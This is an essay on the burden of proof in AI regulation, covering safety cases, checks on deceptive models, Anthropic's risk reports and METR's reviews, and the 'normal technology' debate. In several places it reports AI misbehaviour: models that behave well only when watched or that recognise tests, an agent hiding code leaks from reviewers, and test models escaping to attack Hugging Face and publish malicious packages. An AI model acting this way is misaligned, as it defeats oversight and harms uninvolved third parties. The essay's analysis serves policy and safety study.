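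The proposal therefore draws on evidence from tests of the model's behaviour, from its internals (the calculations that lead to its answers) and from how the developer trained it. Regulators could also look at the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. To check a tool for reading internals, researchers could build 100 models that all behave the same way in the chosen situations. Some would follow instructions for the reasons their developers intended, and others only because they inferred that someone was watching. The tool would have to identify the deceptive models from their internals alone.

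If 50 of the 100 models were deceptive and the tool caught them all, the rule of three implies that it could still miss up to 6 per cent of such models. The result would also cover only the kinds of deception that the researchers knew how to build. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* found no case in which research on the internal workings of models had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. Even with better tools, deriving a figure of 1 in 100,000 from this mixture of evidence would take a great deal of judgement.

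Some more ambitious researchers want mathematical proof, though of a limited kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability, so it need not rule out every accident.

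For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require that blood sugar stay above a dangerously low level with a stated probability. A proof could cover every sequence of readings the pump might receive, including those nobody had tested, but it would not cover a patient whose body behaved differently from the model.

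*Affirmative safety* divides the work into finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if it were true, and then proving that statement. Computers can help with the second step by checking proofs too long for any person to follow. For a general-purpose assistant, the first step is already difficult. Nobody has written down, in mathematical terms, what it would mean for an assistant to do what people intend across law, medicine, programming and all its other uses, and a world model for that assistant would have to include the people who use it.

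A rule that required such a guarantee for every frontier model today would therefore be a ban, as critics say. The ban could be temporary, because research might eventually supply the missing specification, although it will never let testers try every situation. Supporters of *Affirmative safety* accept that wait. They disagree with the critics about whether the possible harm is large enough to justify it, and showing that nobody can yet meet the standard does not settle that disagreement.

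### How a safety case works

Most recent proposals favour a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to military aircraft, offshore oil and other fields. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Marie Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI.

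Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer might make that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one even if the model tried, that the model is capable of harm but trustworthy enough not to cause it, or that other AI systems which have themselves earned trust judge the model to be safe. Only the argument from trustworthiness depends directly on showing that the model itself is aligned, so a developer can have a good safety case without settling that question.

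Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to maintain its software, and must show that the chance of the agent leaking customers' card details in the next year is at most 1 in 100. Suppose also that the agent will make 10,000 code changes in that time.

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the card details itself, so it could leak them only by writing code that does | Access settings, and a failed attempt by security testers to reach the data from the agent's account | A forgotten password somewhere in the code |
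| At most 1 change in 10,000 contains a leak | 30,000 test changes with no leak | Signs that the agent works differently in tests |
| Human reviewers miss at most 1 leak in 100 | 300 planted leaks, all caught | Planted leaks that are easier to spot than real ones |

Both numerical limits come from the rule of three. Together they give

10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/100 leaks per year.

The shop can be 95 per cent confident in each limit, so it can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold. It appears to have met the standard without proving anything about the agent's goals.

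The table also shows that the argument could fail if reviewers are worse at catching the agent's leaks than planted ones, because the calculation assumes they are equally good at both. If the agent disguised its leaks and reviewers missed half of them, the expected rate would rise from one leak a century to one every two years. An assessor who suspects this can ask for better-disguised planted leaks. Alternatively, the shop can move the card details to a separate payment company, so that its own code never handles them. This would make the system safer whatever the agent's goals are, so the argument would need less evidence about them.

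### What safety engineers think is missing

Engineers who work on safety cases in other industries have criticized the AI versions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan objected that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when design begins and update it until the product goes out of service, whereas the AI versions mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. Aircraft engines are safe because of choices their designers made throughout development, and tests are only one step in the argument. Feakins and colleagues complain that in the AI cases, a model counts as safe because its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong.

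They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template claims that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, then presents test results without explaining why they support the claim. In the shop's case, this would be like reporting the 300 planted leaks without asking whether they resembled real ones.

Another problem is deciding what counts as a danger. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues the wrong goal may cause small harms long before large ones. Feakins and colleagues ask whether the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. An engineer would log the fault as soon as someone found it and record what the developer did about it.

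Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Preparing a safety case did not prevent them from making the same mistake that Feynman found in the Challenger programme.

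Feakins and colleagues sketch their own argument, whose top-level claim is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. Below that claim are two dangers. The model might hide its real goals, or it might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the developer has to give arguments and evidence from development, release and use after release. For weapons, a developer might start by acknowledging that filtering will not remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse to help, add further guardrails because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk and who has accepted it.

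The sketch is a better way to organise the evidence, but it does not supply any that is missing. A developer who followed it would still need a way to tell whether a model hides its goals, and the paper itself says that many quantitative methods from other industries will probably be hard to apply to frontier AI. The paper's criticism does weaken the common argument that AI safety cases can be trusted because safety cases worked in nuclear power and aviation. That record is no reason to trust the AI versions if they leave out the parts that made the method work.

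Some AI researchers also distrust safety cases because they think the format makes people reason worse. Ryan Greenblatt argued this in *Focus Transparency on Risk Reports, Not Safety Cases* (2025) and said developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. A company whose product depends on a finding of safety has an obvious motive to stop looking for risks once it reaches that finding. Feakins and colleagues hold that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod's safety case went wrong in an industry with decades of practice, so the method can't replace review by an outsider who is free to disagree.

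### How good the evidence is now

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run from October 2025, rated the risk that the company's models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 the report had grown to 186 pages, and the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in a post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

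The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case, with eight main claims, some of which have several subclaims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If there were such misalignment, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

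Words like these are hard to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 and that "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent. The chance that a model has unnoticed, pervasive misalignment and that the safeguards would not contain it would then be

1/20 × 40/100 = 1/50.

The chance of a catastrophe is lower than this, because the model might never attempt one or might be unable to carry it out. But those two possibilities would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000 to get from 1 in 50 to the 1 in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* suggests for loss of control. On this reading, much of the argument depends on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe.

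In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

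An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so it matters how well a developer can measure those capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, the main evidence that the model could not do much on its own was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new abilities. When METR (2026) reviewed a February report on whether the company's models could automate research and development, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It agreed with that conclusion after considering later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

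In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR now thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR pointed out that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. A crib maker who tested 3,000 cribs without deciding how many breakages were too many would have the same problem. METR was also uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment, because testers had seen clear misbehaviour that the assessment missed. METR was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for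 weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have that evidence.

Outsiders can check only part of a developer's evidence that its model is aligned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would prefer that outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, rather than audit the claims companies now make. The field has no settled method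 for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a company may simply have trained its model to do well on the available tests.

### What happens when the evidence is missing

The burden of proof matters only if missing evidence has consequences. Anthropic used to accept such a consequence under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Nathan Calvin, a critic cited in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the new version abandoned promises to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risk.

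Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility. He also defended the company's wider strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build powerful AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence when its own models are at the frontier. To support this, he listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse and a delay to the Mythos model.

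AI companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. But a company that can choose when to slow down does not bear the burden of proof as a drug company does. If Anthropic's evidence is weak, METR can criticise it, but Anthropic can still release the model, whereas the FDA would have to refuse a drug with the same gaps in its application.

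Amodei's point about staying at the frontier is a reasonable argument against a promise that only one company makes, since its rivals would continue development anyway, but it is much less persuasive against a law that covers all of them. Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment shows that it no longer wanted to be bound to stop if it could not produce the evidence, not that the evidence was impossible to produce.

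### Which demands a developer can meet

Nobody can show by testing that a model is aligned in every situation, or by counting incidents that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. A law that required developers to do either would amount to a ban. A mathematical proof of alignment may be possible, but researchers do not yet know what theorem they would need to prove.

Developers can already meet several weaker demands. They can limit how often a model makes mistakes that people can recognise in a well-defined use. They can publish a structured argument and let outsiders review it. For models with limited abilities, they have persuaded critical reviewers that the risk of catastrophe is low, although the reviewers relied partly on evidence from outside the companies' reports.

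Most serious proposals require something difficult, a convincing argument that a model is safe even though it could do great harm if it tried. The developer could no longer argue that the model is too weak to do such harm. It would need controls that work even if the model does not cooperate, or evidence about the model's goals that does not depend on how it behaves when it may be under observation. METR did not find enough of either in Anthropic's August report. The critics' objection that proof is impossible does not address this requirement, which is for a convincing argument rather than proof. They would have to argue that the evidence is not worth waiting for, or that other protections are enough.

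## Is the demand for proof special pleading?

Special pleading means applying a rule to one case and not to others without a relevant difference between them. Some critics think that strict AI rules do this. Set out step by step, their argument runs as follows:

1. No regulator requires a company to prove that its drug, aircraft or reactor is safe in every situation.
2. People who want strict rules for AI do require such proof, because they want developers to prove that their models are aligned.
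3. AI does not differ from the other technologies in any way that would justify the extra demand.
4. Without a relevant difference, governments should not ask more of one technology than of others.

If all four premises are true, governments should not ask AI developers for proof.

Regulators do accept some remaining risk, but the main proposals for AI would require convincing evidence that a risk is small, not proof. Critics of those proposals can therefore make only the weaker charge that AI developers would have to provide more evidence than other companies do, or provide it sooner. That charge depends on whether AI is relevantly different and whether AI developers already meet the standards other companies meet.

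### The normal-technology case

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case that AI is not relevantly different from other technologies, although they do not use the phrase "special pleading". In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly. They also expect people to stay in control of it.

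Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine gets an important job only after it has done well in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the command literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A more capable system might behave well until it had power and only then do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. If a deceptive model still gets through, defences outside it, such as secure networks, can limit what it does.

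They still write that governments "can and must" regulate new uses of AI that could do serious harm, as those uses emerge. Their example is the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash, and regulators afterwards introduced new curbs on trading. They also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They oppose requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models, and they oppose bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

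Narayanan and Kapoor therefore apply equal treatment to uses of AI. An AI system in a cockpit should meet aviation's standard, as regulators already require. They think it makes little sense to hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for the risks in every setting where people use it, because the developer cannot know all of those settings. This approach works well for an autopilot or a hiring tool, where somebody has chosen the use and can be asked for evidence about it. It does not cover harm that starts before anyone has put the model to a regulated use.

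### A risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is really zero and further research could find out. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already on course either to hit or to miss, and further measurements showed which. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that have not happened yet and no measurement is likely to settle it.

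The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the idea that governments can treat speculative risks as a separate, lower-priority category. The first of two reasons to doubt that idea is that AI may not belong in the same category as the asteroid. Research could show how training shapes a model's goals, but whether a future system causes a catastrophe also depends on what companies, governments and users do with it.

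The second is that speculative risks are the ones for which it makes most sense to wait for evidence. Suppose, with made-up figures, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is *p*. A year of research would settle the question, at a cost of 2 in delayed benefits. On average, releasing the model now is worth

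10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*,

while waiting, and then releasing the model only if it is harmless, is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 2.

Waiting is better when 1,000*p* is greater than 2, or when the chance of danger is above 1 in 500. If research could never settle the question, waiting a year would achieve nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good objection to this calculation, which is that nobody knows *p*. They say that without past cases or a precise model, personal estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 lead to opposite decisions. The research might also take ten years or fail to settle anything.

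Forecasts from November 2026 illustrate the problem, because they are personal judgements about what AI will be able to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed an "intelligence explosion" that would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at over 50 per cent. In another of Patel's interviews, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from these forecasts requires a further judgement about what AI will in fact do.

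But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their figures were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to need a serious plan. An imprecise estimate can still be good enough for a decision if every plausible value supports the same choice. Whether that is true of AI depends on how low the plausible values go, and people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view would include values much lower than 20 per cent.

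The lack of a track record also makes it hard to show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor base their own expectations on electricity, computers and the internet, and say they are describing the median outcome. A median forecast can be correct and still provide almost no information about the worst cases. Aviation has safety rules because some flights might not land safely, even though the median flight does.

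Their objection therefore succeeds against precise limits on the risk of catastrophe, but it does not justify exempting developers from all evidence requirements. Regulators can ask for other kinds of evidence, as the FAA does.

### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change has held up fairly well. In 2025 they cited a study that found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that this took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) he accepted their view of jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Software is the main exception, since AI now writes most of the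 code at the leading AI companies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that their own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

Slow adoption does little to prevent deliberate harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say so themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can start using it against the hospital the day it is released.

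The prediction that people would keep control of AI has fared worse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). The immediate damage was limited. But requiring AI systems to earn important jobs would not have prevented the attack, because nobody had given these models such a job and they were undergoing the kind of test meant to show what they could do.

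The incident also counts against a related argument by the economist Robin Hanson. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he reasoned that the companies that make AI systems, and their customers, bear most of the harm from alignment mistakes and so have good reason to look for them. But the attack hit Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

Many AI safety researchers blame what went wrong on a failure of alignment, while many security experts blame OpenAI for skipping basic precautions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents could help OpenAI avoid responsibility for its decisions.

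In September, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

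They still think that control is a better investment than alignment. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, although controlling more capable agents will take new research. They also find it reassuring that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have counted incidents that agents had hidden well.

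The claim that developers can control today's agents therefore still stands for now, but at least one failure, at one of the largest AI companies, shows that they don't always do so unless required to. The second point matters more to the equal-treatment argument. If the methods exist and a company did not use them, a government has good reason to ask companies to show that they are using them, which would not require any proof about a model's goals.

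Calling deception an engineering problem also gives the critics only limited support, because aircraft manufacturers have to show that they have dealt with engineering problems such as metal fatigue before an aircraft carries passengers. By contrast, METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk from misalignment than the company believed there was.

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident about control partly because they believe AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They made this testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The people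 had been well ahead a year earlier. The prediction has not failed yet, but it is now close to failing.

Their newest statements give more weight to the possibility of a sharp break with the past. In July, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that slow-changing institutions will limit its effects. They take self-improvement seriously but doubt that it is close, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests of open-ended research. However, METR found that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research, which is evidence that self-improvement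 may be close.

This condition makes the view easier to defend but less useful as an argument against strict rules. On this view, AI will behave like earlier technologies unless something unprecedented happens, and people who want strict rules are worried about that possibility.

### Liberty and extraordinary measures

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, without relying on forecasts, that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle explains much of the opposition to California's AI safety bill in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who did not share the bill's assumptions about catastrophe and did not see why those assumptions should bind them.

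The argument is strong against a ban based on a particular prediction, such as a law that forbids a model because superintelligence would kill everyone, but weaker against a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. Europe's principle of "no data, no market" rests only on the fact that nobody knows whether a new chemical is poisonous, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody knows whether the risk from misaligned AI is zero. A reasonable person could also object to living with a danger that someone else has created and not examined.

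They could reply that governments do not ask for data about everything. Garden chair makers submit no safety files, so lawmakers who demand them from AI developers must already believe that AI is more dangerous than garden chairs. That is true, but that belief is much less controversial than a forecast of catastrophe, and the events of 2026 give it some support.

In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor set out three features that make a government measure "extraordinary":

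- It is precautionary, so it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect and have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on what AI companies may release, for example, falls on the companies and their users, although criminals do the damage.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

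These features are matters of degree, and a measure with more of them needs a stronger justification. A precautionary measure also needs a stronger justification if a less restrictive policy could deal with the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor rate voluntary testing before release as "relatively low" on this scale. They think that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare for a model's new abilities. Other measures get quite different results under the same criteria.

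| Measure | Is it precautionary? | Does it restrict people who are not responsible? | Does it bypass normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of a new drug | Yes | No, the company answers for its own drug | No, Congress passed the law |
| Voluntary testing of AI models before release | Yes | Very little, because companies can refuse | Partly, if a president sets it up by order |
| A law that makes developers show they can contain their own agents | Yes | No, the developer runs the agents | No |
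| An emergency order that blocks a model because criminals might misuse it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By these criteria, a law about containing agents is no more extraordinary than drug approval. The second feature fits misuse, where a criminal comes between the company and the victim, but no criminal was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Even for misuse, the distinction is less clear than the essay suggests, because the FDA already counts misuse by other people against an opioid.

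Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence concerns encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide, so it restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later governments undid most of the restrictions. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible, benefits that officials had badly underestimated even though they saw the danger clearly.

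The essay also asks supporters of strict rules whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or stop researchers from moving abroad. It argues that if supporters cannot say where they would stop, their demands will probably grow as AI improves. The question is fair, and a standard that specifies in advance what evidence would be enough answers it better than a requirement that AI be "proven safe".

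### Who is asking for an exemption?

AI developers can also be accused of special pleading. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2024 that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies. A sandwich shop usually has to satisfy a health inspector before it opens. The owner has to show that the fridge is cold and the kitchen is clean, not that no customer will ever fall ill. Russell's point is that AI developers are asking for special treatment if they can release a powerful model without any comparable check.

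Russell's comparison exaggerates, because existing rules for medicine, finance or aviation also apply to AI products in those fields. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. The number of regulations is also a poor measure of how strict they are. But the comparison still holds for general-purpose models. US rules for AI in cockpits or hospitals would not have required OpenAI to show that its test environment was secure.

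Some critics of early regulation want firm evidence of danger before a technology is restricted. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has long defended "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell support the use of evidence but argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before acting. A harm without precedent leaves no record to study, and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. Before 2016, the EPA had similar trouble getting evidence about untested chemicals. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence,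 and the delay protected their business.

A simple example shows why neither rule is neutral. Suppose companies want to release 100 models, 2 of them dangerous, and the available tests give a clear and correct answer for only half of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones. That leaves 50 models in doubt, 1 of them dangerous. If developers bear the burden of proof, the government holds back 49 harmless models and the dangerous one. If the government bears it, companies can release all 50. The right choice depends on whether releasing one dangerous model would be worse than holding back 49 harmless ones, and lawmakers have to make that judgement whichever rule they choose.

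Better tests would leave fewer models in doubt, and the two sides agree on this more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence about AI's risks, and list 15 goals for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies" and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major aim in itself. They add that transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research have support on both sides, yet as of May the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

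The sharpest remaining disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet. In November 2025 Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated on the podcast *Doom Debates* whether governments should ban superintelligence. Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had helped organise a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. He wants AI companies to make the case for safety to independent experts, as drug companies do. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to write such a law. He argued that a loose definition would ban useful systems, and he would rather governments dealt with specific dangers as evidence of them appears.

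Ball's objection is serious. The FDA can require evidence about every new drug partly because a drug is easy to recognise. Tegmark can answer that the regulator need not list every danger in advance, since the company must show that its product is safe enough. But the regulator still has to know which companies to ask. A law of the kind Tegmark wants would have to name the properties that bring an AI system under it, and explain why systems with those properties need more evidence than is required for a new app.

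## Which features of AI could justify a stricter standard?

Six features of AI could justify a stricter standard of evidence than an ordinary app has to meet. The worst harm may have no known limit, and it could fall on people who never agreed to the risk. No theory predicts a model's behaviour from its internals, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The same flaw can be present in millions of copies at once, and a model can be dangerous inside the company before it is released.

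A feature can be a reason for strict rules without being unique to AI. Pathogen research and nuclear power share several of these features, as proponents of the normal-technology view can point out, and both face strict rules partly because of them. If AI resembles these fields, equal treatment would mean strict rules for AI too. The comparison undermines only the claim that AI needs a standard no other technology has faced.

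Some of these features are reasons to ask for evidence earlier, others to ask for stronger evidence, and others to ask for a different kind of evidence.

### Harm with no known limit

Aviation became safe partly because investigators worked out why aircraft crashed and regulators changed the rules in response. This way of learning works only if society can tolerate the failures. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that frontier AI does not meet this condition. A bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, and the builders can estimate the worst case fairly well, but a company that trains a frontier model does not know what its worst case is.

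Three authors who think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster reviewed the safety frameworks that five AI companies published between late 2023 and early 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much risk could remain. They dealt mainly with dangers the companies had already thought of and made little allowance for unforeseen ones. Oil companies, by contrast, use investigations of accidents and near misses to look for risks missing from their records.

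If one failure could be irreversible, a good record also gives little warning. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each new frontier model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe from which there is no recovery. The chance that 69 models in a row cause none is

0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 1/2.

A regulator could easily see 69 safe releases and conclude that the companies knew what they were doing, and the first evidence against that conclusion would come too late to be useful.

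Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 shows that AI can do unbounded harm. Known failures were limited, and people learned from them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a government test. A volunteer refused its malicious code, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. In a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed, the same model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Both incidents were serious, but Anthropic and UK AISI could study them afterwards and change their procedures. The argument that AI could do unbounded harm rests on what more capable systems might do, or what people might do with them, such as making biological weapons.

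Irreversibility is easier to establish. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An ability that worries officials in a closed model may therefore be freely available within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour open models, arguing that defenders can use them too and that a ban would be unenforceable. Even if they are right on both points, testing can only prevent an open model's spread if it happens before release, which is a reason to require evidence earlier, whatever the worst case may be.

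Accidents in pathogen research can also spread across borders. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had been absent for two decades reappeared and spread around the world, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nuclear accidents, by contrast, do mostly local damage, so the country that takes the risk suffers for it. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats nuclear power as the right comparison for AI accidents. The comparison fits an AI system that runs a power station badly, but it is weaker for an agent that can reach computers in any country through the internet.

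Their other reply is that AI systems have to earn important jobs. That would limit the harm only if a system's work in each job revealed the faults that matter in the next.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Stuart Russell has said that governments are letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He is objecting to the lack of consent as well as the danger, since people who play Russian roulette normally risk only their own lives.

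AI has already put people at risk without their consent, though on a small scale. The volunteer whose project Mythos 5 attacked had not agreed to take part in a test, and neither had Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into it. But many of AI's harms fall on people who chose to use it, such as someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice and follows bad advice.

Reactors, factories and cars also endanger bystanders who haven't consented to the risk, so lack of consent does not set AI apart. Regulators usually respond by allowing less risk to remain, which doesn't require a different kind of evidence and doesn't necessarily require evidence sooner.

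Consent does affect who should decide. A patient can discuss a drug's risks with a doctor, but nobody can ask eight billion people about a new model, so a legislature or regulator has to decide for them. A company that profits from the release is a poor substitute. Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing each other but cannot stop alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If so, even a conscientious executive cannot give bystanders the protection they might ask for without a rule that binds every company.

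People who would benefit from a model have not agreed to wait for it either. A patient whose treatment arrives three years late also bears a risk that someone else chose. This is a good reason to doubt that lack of consent settles the matter, but a weaker objection to requiring evidence, because the government has to know roughly how large both risks are before it can choose between them fairly.

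### No theory that predicts behaviour

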